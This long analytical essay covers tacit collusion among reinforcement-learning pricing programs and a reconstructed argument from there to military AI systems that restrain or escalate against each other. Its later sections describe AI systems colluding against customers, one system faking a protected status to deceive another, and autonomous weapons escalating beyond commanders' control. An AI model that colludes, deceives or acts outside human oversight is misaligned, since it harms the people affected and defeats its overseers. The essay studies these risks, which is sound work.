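The payoffs in the table correspond to g = 4/3, apart from a change of units, so the critical rate is about 0.29. If the programs make at least 29 percent of their choices at random, they end up charging low whatever their starting estimates. Below that rate, the starting estimates determine whether they end up charging low or enter the high-price cycle. At an exploration rate of 10 percent, the formula for the cycle implies that the high price is ahead about 94 percent of the time. Researchers usually choose a rate of 10 percent or less.

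The proof assumes that both programs start with the same estimates, though Banchio and Mantegazza also find coupling without that assumption. An observer would see long spells of high prices broken by short price wars. The strategy Green and Porter describe would produce the same pattern, but these programs have no memory and cannot punish anyone.

### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar diagnosis from simulations of battery operators, which are programs that buy and sell a good they can store. The programs had no instruction except to maximize profit and learned only from past market prices and their own payoffs. They quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than highly sophisticated programs, could explain this, and show that a regulator may be able to restore competition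 by intervening while the programs are still learning.

Chica and colleagues prove that programs that remember the last round's prices will charge a high price forever once exploration ends if two conditions hold. First, the high price has the highest estimated value both in the situation that the last exploratory round produced and in the situation where every program has just charged the high price. Second, when every program has just charged the high price, no other price has an estimated value above the value of charging the high price forever.

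In the two-price example with a discount factor of 0.9, that value is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Suppose exploration ends after a round in which both sellers charged high, and each program's estimates are 70 for charging high again and 60 for undercutting. Both conditions hold. Each program keeps charging high, and its estimate for that price climbs towards 100. The estimate for undercutting stays at 60 because the program never undercuts again. If the rival had kept charging high regardless, undercutting in every round would have been worth 140.

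Chica and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of lock-in. For programs that start with a table full of zeros, that bound is at most 1 in 50,625 with two sellers and 15 prices, so it does not establish that lock-in is common. The two conditions can also hold for the reason Calvano and colleagues give. Chica and colleagues note that after long exploration, a program may have a low estimate for undercutting because it has undercut many times and met with retaliation. We therefore cannot tell from the proof which explanation fits the original experiments.

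Other learning methods often lead to competition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* covers bandit algorithms, which learn only from the profit of the price they charged and usually keep no record of rivals' prices. It proves that one large family of these algorithms ends at or next to the competitive price in standard markets. In its simulations, high prices lasted only when a few sellers all used the same version of certain methods, such as Q-learning or UCB, which favors prices it has tried less often. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also finds that most standard learners end near the competitive price in a simple market where the cheaper seller takes all the customers.

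These results support the view that high prices depend on the design of the learning method. They are weaker evidence about retaliation, because a program that cannot see or remember its rival's price cannot learn to retaliate.

### What a forced price cut can show

Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price and interpreted its rival's response as punishment, but other researchers have questioned whether this test can show punishment.

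Epivent and Lambin repeated the test in the same market, but forced a program to raise its price. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount, the rival responded with the same kind of price war that followed a cut. A seller that wants to protect high prices has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishing increases could be part of an equilibrium, but point out that it has no counterpart in documented collusion among people. When they extended the range of available prices downward, the programs punished increases that moved prices up towards the competitive level. This suggests that the programs react to any departure from their usual pattern, including departures that would raise profits.

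Den Boer and colleagues raise a different objection in *Artificial Collusion*. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they show that a pair of pricing rules can pass the forced-cut test without being an equilibrium or a reward-and-punishment scheme. The rival responds by cutting its own price, prices return to their earlier level and the forced cut does not pay, yet one of the sellers could still gain by changing its rule.

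This can happen because the test tries only one price for one round. Suppose two sellers have settled at 1.78 in the market that Calvano and colleagues used, and a forced cut to 1.62 sets off a price war. If the rival ignored a cut to 1.70, a seller could charge 1.70 forever and earn almost 7 percent more per round, and the test would miss it.

Den Boer and colleagues conclude that a proper test has to compare a program's rule with every alternative rule. They did this for markets with two prices, where a program that remembers the last round can be in four situations and has only 16 possible rules. With 15 prices and 225 situations, the number of possible rules has 265 digits, so nobody can check them one by one.

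### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoided this problem by using a standard method called dynamic programming. Once learning is off, a trained program always sets the same price in the same situation, so its partner faces a fixed environment. Dynamic programming can then find the partner's best plan without listing every rule. It calculates the long-run value of each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 situations, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing.

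In each of the 1,024 co-trained pairs, two programs had learned by playing against each other for 2 million rounds. The average collusion index was 0.67. All measurements use frozen policies, meaning the programs' behaviour after learning is switched off.

The forced price cut earned the program an extra 0.035 on average in the round of the cut but reduced its discounted profit over the following rounds by 0.208. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of the pairs. In the other 78, the rival cut its price too little to cancel the gain.

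The best plan, by contrast, raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing their best plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the pairs deter a single price cut followed by a return to the old rule, but not the plan that would profit a seller most. In their view, high prices last because neither program tries such a plan.

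A seller whose partner keeps its price at 1.78 can raise its profit by only about 10 percent. An average gain of 17.5 percent therefore suggests that many of the best plans also steer the partner towards higher prices, or that some programs were earning much less than their partners.

The researchers also asked why prices return after a disturbance. In a frozen pair, the last two prices determine the next two. Only 225 pairs of prices are possible, so prices must eventually settle into a repeating loop, which may be a single constant pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, there was only one loop, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price fell in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and prices then returned just as they had after a cut.

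Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also disturbed pairs whose tables they had filled with random numbers. Prices returned to their earlier level in 70 percent of these trials, against 99 percent for the trained pairs, and took about 14 rounds instead of 5. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but prices usually returned without it.

The single loop does not rule out punishment, however. Suppose the two sellers in the two-price example charge high if their last prices matched and low if they differed. After a cut, both charge low for one round and then return to high, and prices also return to high after any other disturbance. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the undercutter gains 4 at once and loses 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the next round, so undercutting is profitable and the rule is not an equilibrium. If undercutting earned 13 instead of 14, the gain would be only 3.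 The same rule would then be an equilibrium with a real punishment, and prices would still return to high from every starting point. The two cases differ in whether undercutting is profitable, so the profit from the best plan is much stronger evidence than the loop.

The researchers also compared each program's response to its rival's last price with the response that would earn the most in a single round. The correlation averaged only 0.18 and was strongly negative for some programs. This is weak evidence against retaliation, since a seller that punishes a rival may have to give up some profit in that round. The researchers then wrote two punishment rules by hand, one that forgives and one that never does, and both fitted into the table the programs use. The programs could therefore have represented a working punishment rule, but the learning process did not produce one.

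Lopes de Moraes and De Losso blame the way exploration fades. As random choices become rarer, the programs spend more time near their usual prices, and the rest of the table keeps its starting values or reflects only a few tries. A larger table should make this worse. When the researchers increased the number of available prices but kept training at 2 million rounds, the average collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. The result supports their account of how coordination forms. It also implies that the high index in the standard experiment depends partly on the small number of available prices.

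### The case for genuine collusion after the audit

The strongest evidence for the retaliation view is still the 2023 genuine-or-spurious test, in which programs that explored at random priced competitively unless they had both memory and patience. Spontaneous coupling requires neither memory nor patience, so it cannot fully explain the high prices in the original experiment.

Banchio and Mantegazza's threshold may explain why coupling did not appear in that test. Their simulated programs started with optimistic estimates and always explored at the same low rate. Programs that begin by choosing entirely at random are above the threshold at first, so they learn to charge low prices. When exploration later falls below the threshold, the competitive outcome is still stable, so the programs can stay there. If this is right, coupling is a danger mainly for programs that explore little from the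 start.

Researchers still disagree about what memory and patience add. Calvano and colleagues think they make deterrence possible. The audit supports this for the single price cut they tested, but found that the deterrence does not extend to better plans. Using the 2023 paper's terms, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence genuine against a one-round cut and spurious against the best plan.

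A defender of the retaliation view could reply that the best plan is too high a standard. Calculating it requires the rival's complete pricing rule, and a competitor that learned by trial and error might never find that plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that no learning program does this calculation. But a competitor needs only a profitable plan, and some may find one. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the ones that seemed to collude. They suggest that better algorithms may sometimes reduce the problem.

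The two sides also need to reconcile their measurements, since Calvano and colleagues counted about half of their sessions as equilibria and found that the rest came close. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say that, as they understand the procedure, the original calculation let a program change one price and then return to its learned rule. A program that keeps departing from that rule can do better, because it can exploit situations that normal play never reaches. If the original calculation already allowed for the best choices after the first change, the two results would conflict, and the explanation would have to lie in how the programs trained.

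The training procedure makes some difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main set of 1,024 pairs for a fixed 2 million rounds and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues used no restarts and stopped only when the programs' choices were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs that way, the forced cut was unprofitable in all five. The best plan still raised profit by 10.4 percent on average, a smaller gain than the earlier 17.5 percent. Five pairs are too few to test the claim that half of all sessions end in equilibrium, and the researchers say that a larger set would be desirable.

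The audit also covers only one learning method in one market, with one demand formula, 15 prices in the main tests and a discount factor of 0.95. Researchers could repeat the forced price increase with neural-network programs, but the argument that every sequence of prices must end in a loop depends on a finite table. Some of Frick's faster programs made a price cut unprofitable, but nobody has yet shown whether they would also deter the best plan against them.

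## The argument from pricing agents to military agents

Whichever side is right about what keeps prices high, two programs that learn from their own profits can settle into a pattern that nobody told them to choose. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) traces the subject to the question of how agents learn in games, which need not involve prices. Drones that patrol the same border, or programs that jam each other's radar, could also meet repeatedly and adjust to each other.

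Nobody appears to have argued step by step from pricing agents to military ones, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Its premises come from the pricing experiments, and the case for each outcome comes from older work on war and repeated games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) comes closest to making this argument. It discusses price collusion and military escalation in the same classification of risks, but as separate problems with separate examples.

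### Five premises

1. Two learning systems, fielded by opposing militaries, meet repeatedly.
2. Their interests partly coincide, so both sides prefer some outcomes to others.
3. Each system learns from its own payoff.
4. Each system can observe the other's moves.
5. Nobody specifies the joint outcome.

If all five hold, the two systems may settle into a pattern that no designer chose. The pattern could be restraining, with the agents holding back from attacking each other, or escalatory, with the agents continuing to attack or provoke. The conclusion is only that this may happen, because the pricing experiments show that such patterns can form in a small simulated market, but not how often they would form elsewhere.

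In the military version of the earlier two-price example, holding back replaces the high price and provoking replaces the low one. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B holds back | B provokes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **A provokes** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

In this game, peace corresponds to collusion, and constant provocation corresponds to price competition. Most standard learning methods end up near the competitive price in simple markets. That is reassuring about prices, but if military encounters had this game's payoffs, the same methods would tend to end in hostility.

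Military encounters may have payoffs other than those in the table, which are for a prisoner's dilemma. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems describes three games that scholars of international politics use. Arms races are the usual example of the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side would hold back if it were sure that the other would too. In chicken, a clash is the worst outcome for both, so each side wants the other to give way. The form of the game affects how much the agents have to learn. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in a single meeting, without any threat, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the agents must follow a retaliation rule or fail to notice that provoking would raise their payoff.

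### Restraint without talking

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, made the classic case for restraint in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that enemies who cannot or will not talk can still bargain through what they do and what they conspicuously don't do, which he called tacit bargaining. To show how it works, he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had no way to arrange it. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These choices were better than the alternatives only because each person expected the other to think of them.

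Schelling thought limits in war work the same way. Armies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Both sides can recognise a limit of "no gas" without discussion, but "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies cannot settle without communicating.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2019), an article on the King's College London research blog Defence in Depth, compares tacit bargaining to a driver and a pedestrian at a crossing, each working out what the other intends and knowing that the other is doing the same. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Pricing programs suggest that agents can coordinate without it, since a Q-learner has no model of its rival. But two such programs share only what they learned together, and the rules that emerged in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues had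 little in common across sessions. A limit that two military systems reached in this way might be inconspicuous, and their own commanders might not notice it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) notes that unstated agreements between states can produce mutual restraint. CNAS's earlier *AI and International Stability* (2021) mentions apparent tacit restraint by the United States and the Soviet Union over neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons. It also warns that restraint often collapsed in wartime even when both sides wanted it.

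The best-known case comes from the First World War. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes how opposing units on the Western Front tacitly spared each other, which soldiers called "live and let live". One British officer found the men in the trenches ignoring Germans in plain view, and resolved to stop this when his own unit took over. Axelrod calls the practice endemic. It flourished even though senior officers opposed it and could easily suppress any open truce.

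He explains it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The same small units faced each other for long periods, so each could retaliate when shot at and hold fire when the other side did. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes soldiers frying bacon and sausages, although the smoke would have drawn gunfire in an active sector, and some units keeping milking cows. Each side returned fire when attacked, but both preferred to keep the sector quiet.

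The trenches are the closest military case to one in which all five premises held, and the result was restraint that nobody had planned. The comparison is weakened, though, because the Institute for Advanced Study attributes the truces to both self-interest and empathy, and a program that learns from its payoffs has nothing that corresponds to empathy.

Scholars also dispute Axelrod's explanation. An article on Good Authority, a political science site, argues that he misapplied game theory to the trenches, a point that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made in a 1986 review. If a soldier gains nothing by shooting at a quiet enemy and only invites return fire, holding back is best for him even in a single encounter. The situation is then not a prisoner's dilemma, and repetition is not needed to explain his restraint.

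Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, raises a problem for the usual view that the soldiers played tit-for-tat, copying the other side's last move. If both sides strictly followed that rule, one stray attack would start an endless chain of retaliation. In the trenches, snipers and artillery did attack occasionally and the other side retaliated, but the exchanges stayed under control. This looks more like the short price wars that followed a forced price cut in the pricing experiments. If agents retaliate only briefly, restraint between them could survive occasional accidental attacks.

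Commanders saw the truces as a failure to fight, and in the second half of the war they took closer control of the trenches and ordered specific raids. Soldiers could satisfy an officer by firing their rifles harmlessly, but a raid was hard to fake because it produced prisoners or casualties. Military learning systems could meet a similar response. If two sets of drones learned to leave each other alone along a border, most of the public would probably welcome it, but the officer responsible for one set might conclude that it had stopped doing its job and order its designers to retrain it.

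### Hostility that neither side wants

Repeated meetings can also sustain hostility, since the folk theorem allows equilibria that are worse for every player than one-shot play. The following payoffs show how this can happen between two forces that would never gain by attacking in a single encounter.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 0, B earns 8 |
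| **A attacks** | A earns 8, B earns 0 | A earns −2, B earns −2 |

Holding back earns 2 more than attacking, whatever the other side does. Suppose both sides follow a rule of taking turns to attack. If one side breaks the rule, both attack in the next round, and then the turns resume with the side that broke it as the first target.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a side that attacks when its turn comes earns 8 and 0 in alternate rounds, starting with 8, which is worth 8/(1 − 0.81), or about 42.1. If it holds back, it earns 10 now, −2 in the next round, and 0 in the round after that, when the other side attacks it before its next turn. That is worth 10 − 1.8 + 0.729 × 42.1, or about 38.9, so each side attacks on schedule. Refusing to take part in the punishment doesn't help either, because that only restarts it. The feud is an equilibrium in the strict sense, although permanent peace would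 be worth 100 to each side.

The theorem shows that feuds like this can exist, but it gives no reason to think learning agents would find one. Trial and error seems unlikely to produce such an elaborate rule. Calvano and colleagues' programs almost never learned to respond well in every situation, and this feud requires both sides to do so.

A simpler route to hostility requires only that the agents stop exploring. In the first table, if each agent has learned to copy its rival's last move and both have just provoked, both will keep provoking and earn 6 a round, which is worth 60 at a discount factor of 0.9. If A held back from then on, it would earn 2 in the first round, and once B copied it, both would earn 10 in every later round, which is worth 2 + 90 = 92 to A. But A's estimate of the value of holding back may date from early in training, when B provoked whatever A did. Once A stops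 exploring, it never tries holding back again, so it never learns that B now copies it.

This is the low-price version of the lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) also provides some experimental support. Agents that trained against only one other learning agent fell into mutual defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas agents that trained with a mixed pool of partners learned to cooperate.

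More exploration would not necessarily help agents without memory. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies bandit algorithms, which usually have no memory. Collusion always emerges when two identical sellers both use a bandit algorithm with no randomness in its choices, but it never lasts in the long run when both use one of a broad class of algorithms that keep some randomness. In the military version of the game, agents that kept experimenting would therefore end up provoking each other, because provoking earns more in every round and agents without memory cannot reward restraint. Exploration can move a pair out of hostility only if at least one agent responds to what the other does.

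The pricing studies also disagree about how much randomness is enough. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, high prices kept returning despite some exploration. Evidence could settle this for particular learning methods, but the answer may matter less for weapons. Militaries have a strong reason to forbid exploration in the field, since a random attack could kill people and start a war, while a random price cut costs a firm a few percent of its profit.

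### How Hammond and colleagues divide the failures

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives overlap. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly overlapping objectives fail to cooperate although people want them to. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between sellers in a market, where competition benefits customers.

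Their case study of collusion is the German petrol market, where retailers adopted pricing software. Their case study of conflict is a set of simulations in which language models acting for nations escalated. They link the petrol case to selection pressures, meaning that training and users' choices may favor undesirable behavior, and to emergent agency, in which a group of systems acquires goals or abilities that no single one has. They link military escalation instead to destabilizing dynamics, the feedback loops that can arise when systems adapt to each other.

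Pricing and war end up in different categories because people want different things from the agents, but the same learning process could produce outcomes in either category. The difference may therefore not count against the inference from pricing agents to military agents. Two agents that learn to hold back would be colluding if they sold petrol, which is a failure, but the same behaviour would be a success if they guarded a border. The reverse would be true if they learned to compete aggressively.

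The remedies for conflict and collusion also work in opposite directions. Against conflict, Hammond and colleagues suggest research on trust between agents, ways for agents to reward each other's cooperation, and cooperative dispositions. Against collusion, they cite work on intervening in the learning process to stop cooperation from forming. A military that borrowed competition regulators' methods against collusion might remove the restraint that the public would want to keep.

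Their definition of conflict excludes some outcomes that few people would call peaceful. They count an outcome in a mixed-motive game as conflict if another outcome would make one side better off without making the other worse off. In the first table, mutual provocation counts as conflict because both sides would prefer mutual restraint. A pattern in which A always provokes and B always gives way does not count, because every alternative is worse for A. Two learning systems could settle into that pattern.

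### Too few meetings

The most practical objection is that rival forces don't meet often enough to learn from each other. Even the 50,000 rounds that Frick's faster pricing programs needed would take almost 14 years at ten meetings a day. Wars and crises are rarer still. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that there have been too few for an algorithm to learn many patterns from them.

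Confrontations short of war are much more common. CNAS lists the India–Pakistan and China–India borders, the South China Sea, the Black Sea and Syria as places where rival forces regularly confront each other. Some contests also involve very fast exchanges, such as those between a radar and a jammer, which could respond to each other thousands of times in an hour. That is enough even for an algorithm that learns slowly.

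A military could also train its system in simulation, as Calvano and colleagues suggest firms would do. This answers the objection about time but weakens the inference from pricing agents. In simulation, the system learns against its designers' model of the enemy rather than the enemy's real system, so results about programs that learned together do not apply directly to it. Researchers can investigate both points by counting how often systems of a given type meet and by testing whether learned patterns persist when the partner changes.

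### A first strike that ends the game

Even if two sides met often, the threat of retaliation would not deter a single attack that left the victim unable to retaliate. Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, a commentary by two former or serving US soldiers and a mathematician, treats escalation as a prisoner's dilemma played once. In such a game, attacking would be the best option for a system that aims only to win the battle, and the system could start a wider war that neither side wanted.

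The first table shows how large this effect has to be. Suppose that an attack disarms the victim with probability *w*. If it succeeds, the attacker earns 14 in every round. If it fails, the attacker earns 14 once and then 6 in every later round, because the victim retaliates permanently. With a discount factor of 0.9, attacking is worth

14 + 9 × [14*w* + 6(1 − *w*)] = 68 + 72*w*

Mutual restraint is worth 100, so attacking is the better choice if *w* is above about 0.44. Below that, the prospect of retaliation still deters an attack. Nuclear powers apply the same reasoning when they hide missiles in submarines, where an enemy's first strike is unlikely to destroy them.

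The objection is therefore strong for weapons that could disarm an enemy and weak for harassment, jamming or border incidents, where no single move is decisive. Military analysts already study how decisive a given attack would be. A fixed end date also undermines cooperation, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played a repeated security game, and every game with a finite horizon ended in conflict.

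A decisive first strike also prevents learning by trial and error. A pricing program can undercut its rival many times and gradually correct its estimate of what undercutting earns. A military system that starts a war may not get a second try, so any estimate it has of the value of attacking must come from simulation or from its designers, and repeated encounters in the field would never test it.

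### Opposed aims

Hammond and colleagues argue that in the vast majority of real interactions, the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. If war were instead a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, as many people think, neither side could gain from restraint and the second premise would fail. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that even the United States and China may share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war, and cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

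But these are the interests of states, and a learning system pursues only the payoff its designers give it. Suppose designers who want their system to beat the enemy score it by its own result minus the enemy's. In the first table, mutual restraint then scores 10 − 10 = 0 and mutual provocation scores 6 − 6 = 0. Provoking an enemy that holds back scores 14 − 2 = 12, and holding back against one that provokes scores −12. Provoking therefore scores higher whatever the enemy does. Mutual restraint scores no better than mutual provocation, so the systems would gain nothing from peace even if both states wanted it.

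The most serious weakness in the case for restraint seems to be that a military agent's training payoff may not match the state's interest in security. A firm that wants profit can use profit as the payoff for its pricing program, but a military has no single number for security, and designers may be tempted to count targets destroyed or simulated battles won because these are easy to measure. Examining the payoffs that militaries actually use in training would show how often the second premise holds for the systems as well as for the states.

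### Hidden and faked moves

Military forces hide what they do, unlike the sellers in the standard pricing experiment, and a victim may not know who attacked it or whether the attack was deliberate. CNAS points out that when an autonomous system opens fire, the other side may be unable to tell whether its commanders intended it to. A retaliation rule is hard to follow without this information.

The pricing evidence partly answers this objection. Calzolari and colleagues' programs restricted their output although they could see only a noisy market price. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports a similar result for simulated electricity producers that had only imperfect public information about each other. They learned to bid in ways that kept prices above the competitive level, particularly when network limits restricted where power could flow. The study checked suspicious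 cases against three indicators of tacit collusion, but it presents its results as a warning rather than as conclusive evidence.

In both studies, however, the information came from the market and no seller could forge it, whereas an enemy can forge information. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes a system that simulates a protected status, such as that of a medical vehicle, so that the opposing system holds its fire, and then exploits this to attack. Random noise makes a rival's behavior harder to read, but deception singles out agents that show restraint, and they may learn that holding back gets them attacked. Nobody seems to have tested whether learned restraint survives a partner that can fake its signals. Researchers could add such a partner to the existing pricing experiments fairly easily.

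Deception works only until the other side discovers it. The soldiers in the trenches could hear every shot, and most of the contested borders CNAS lists are under heavy surveillance. The objection is therefore stronger in cyberspace than on a border under constant watch.

### Commanders who intervene

The last objection is that people will not leave the outcome to machines. CSIS considers it almost certain that a human will be in the loop in a crisis, and thinks senior leaders are unlikely to hand every decision to an algorithm. It bases this partly on wargames it ran in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups, only one of which knew how far a rival nuclear power had adopted AI. The groups' responses to the crisis did not differ significantly. Players in both combined diplomacy with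 other measures and looked for ways to talk to the rival's leaders.

The games are good evidence that experienced people look for a way out of a crisis, but weak evidence about learning systems, because the organizers scripted the rival's moves in advance and no two algorithms interacted. With only 29 players, the comparison could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

People may not be able to intervene quickly enough. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that commanders with only minutes to decide would tend to accept a machine's judgment. It also says intervention can make matters worse, as when investors deepened the stock market's 2010 flash crash by selling their holdings. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no central authority could stop the fighting on both sides of a battlefield. CNAS adds that militaries use autonomous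 systems partly because these systems can keep operating without a radio link, and a commander cannot recall a system that is out of contact.

Commanders have more time to end a pattern that develops slowly, but they have to notice it first. Escalation through many small provocations might look like an ordinary bad month on a tense border, and restraint would look like a quiet month. When commanders do notice, they may intervene against restraint as well as escalation, as the raids on the Western Front show. Records of how often and why operators override their systems would be better evidence than a forecast that they will.

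The rules that commanders set in advance do not remove the fifth premise either. Each state can limit what its own system does, but the joint outcome depends on both systems, and neither state sees the other's rules. Human soldiers can use judgment where the rules fall short. CNAS wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand guidance such as an order to defend the country's territorial claims without starting a war. Language models have since become much better at interpreting such instructions, but a system that only maximizes a payoff can still learn the limit only from its payoffs.

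States could deliberately make the fifth premise false by agreeing on the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems. A precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union regulated dangerous maneuvers by their navies. Such agreements do not always prevent violence. Chinese and Indian troops fought on their disputed border in 2020 despite several agreements, but CNAS reports that both sides generally followed a rule against firearms, which probably reduced the number of deaths. The soldiers could follow that rule because someone had told them about it. A system that learns only from its payoffs would follow it only if its designers restricted its actions or lowered its payoff for breaking the rule.

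## What happens when pricing agents meet new partners

In the standard pricing experiment, two programs play each other for a million rounds or more before anyone measures their prices. Opposing militaries would not train their learning systems together, so each system would first face an unfamiliar opponent. The pricing results are better evidence about that first encounter if each program has learned a strategy that works with any partner than if high prices depend on two particular programs having adapted to each other.

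Experimental economists study this issue in people by comparing partners, who play together throughout, with strangers, who are new to each other. Researchers can make the same comparison with programs by pairing a program with one from a different training run, which is called rematching.

### Rematching after training

The learned rules varied so much between sessions that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues suggested studying the programs in pairs. When they paired trained programs with new partners and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent and then partly recovered, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. Calvano and colleagues concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific".

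*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports that rematched programs took roughly 40,000 rounds to return to collusion. That is a small fraction of the original training, but a seller that changed its price every 15 minutes would need more than a year to complete that many rounds.

Because those programs were still learning, the test mixes what they had learned before the new pairing with what they learned during it. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn separated the two in 2022 by switching learning off in the new pairings. Their programs could choose among 20 prices and came from training sessions that differed only in the random numbers used. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the rematched programs returned to competitive pricing on average.

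Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then ran the frozen test on the 1,024 pairs they had audited for retaliation. They made 2,000 random matches between programs from different runs and averaged the long-run prices over all 225 starting situations. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, meaning the average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53. The average price was below the competitive price in 7.4 percent of the matches.

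Being used to different high prices does not fully explain why programs with new partners fail to coordinate. The index was still only 0.138 when the matched programs came from pairs that had settled at the same price. These programs agreed on the price but no longer had a way of getting back to it.

We cannot tell from the collapse whether the original pairs used retaliation. If they did, each program would respond to a stranger's unfamiliar prices with low prices of its own, and the two could keep punishing each other. But prices could also collapse without retaliation, because the strangers would be in parts of their tables that they had rarely tried. Random prices would give an index of about 0.5, so the strangers' low prices are not purely random. They probably reflect early training, when every program faced a rival that priced at random and undercutting was profitable.

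### Overfitting to a partner

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, like Eschenbaum and his co-authors, blame overfitting. A machine-learning system overfits when it does well on the examples it learned from but badly on new ones. A pricing program learns from the situations that it and its partner create, so a new partner leads it into situations it has seldom seen.

In the two-price game, two cooperative programs can fail when paired with each other. Suppose type X charges the high price if both programs charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise, while type Y always charges the high price. Each type soon returns to high prices when it plays its own type.

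If an X program meets a Y program, both charge high until one undercuts the other by accident. The prices then differ, so X charges low in the next round while Y charges high. The prices differ again, so X keeps charging low. From then on X earns 14 in every round and Y earns 2, although each cooperates perfectly with programs of its own type.

According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion survived a change of partner when each program could see only its own last price. Such a program has less to overfit to because it cannot see its partner's prices. But this also means it cannot retaliate, and a rival that kept learning could probably exploit it.

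### A partner that would have cooperated

When a pricing program meets a new partner, the partner's rule may be as badly adapted to the pairing as its own, so a failure to cooperate doesn't show whether either program could cooperate with a reliable partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether programs could do so by using a scripted partner that follows a grim trigger, which means it charges the competitive price permanently once the program deviates.

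If a game begins at random prices, the script may treat the first price as an undercut and never cooperate, whatever the trained program does. The researchers therefore started every game at the cooperative price. The script would have kept to that price indefinitely if it had not been undercut, but 1,577 of the 2,048 trained programs (77 percent) undercut it within four rounds, and cooperation never resumed. Four of five programs trained under Calvano and colleagues' original stopping rule did the same.

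The trained programs also played eight other scripted strategies, and the average index over all nine was 0.155. The index was lowest, at 0.12, against a partner that always charged the competitive price, and highest, at 0.22, against one that always charged the monopoly price. These figures must describe the trained program's own prices, since a partner charging the monopoly price would alone keep the two sellers' average above 0.4.

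An index of 0.22 corresponds to a price of about 1.57. The most profitable single-round reply to a partner at the monopoly price is about 1.66, so on average the programs undercut by more than the most profitable amount. They were probably applying rules they had hardly tested rather than skilfully exploiting a generous partner.

### Strangers that keep learning

Frozen programs can't adjust to a new partner, but a firm could let its program keep learning. Luo and colleagues studied which programs firms would choose if they knew their programs would meet new partners. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners in the standard market and sorted the resulting 1,000 programs by how much each earned with its training partner and against a rival that played the best possible reply to it.

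Luo and colleagues took three groups of programs from this pool. The first colluded little even with their training partners, the second colluded with their partners but were easy to exploit, and the third earned well in both tests. They combined these groups with fast, medium and slow learning rates, added programs with random starting tables, and had them all play each other. They redrew any pair that had trained together.

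They then looked for choices where neither firm would gain by switching to another program on the list. In one, both firms used an exploitable program that learned fast. Over 10,000 rounds, about three months at one price change every 15 minutes, these pairs reached about 70 percent on the profit version of the collusion index. In another, each firm chose at random among several programs, and the average was about 50 percent. Pairs trained together could exceed 80 percent.

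Programs that keep learning can therefore coordinate with strangers much sooner than the earlier rematching suggested. However, this result depends on optimistic starting values. Luo and colleagues rescaled each program's estimates to the level that successful collusion would justify, so a program's current price soon earns less than estimated and the program tries others. With lower starting values, firms did better with programs that were hard to exploit from the outset, and collusion fell. It also fell when programs interacted for only 3,000 rounds.

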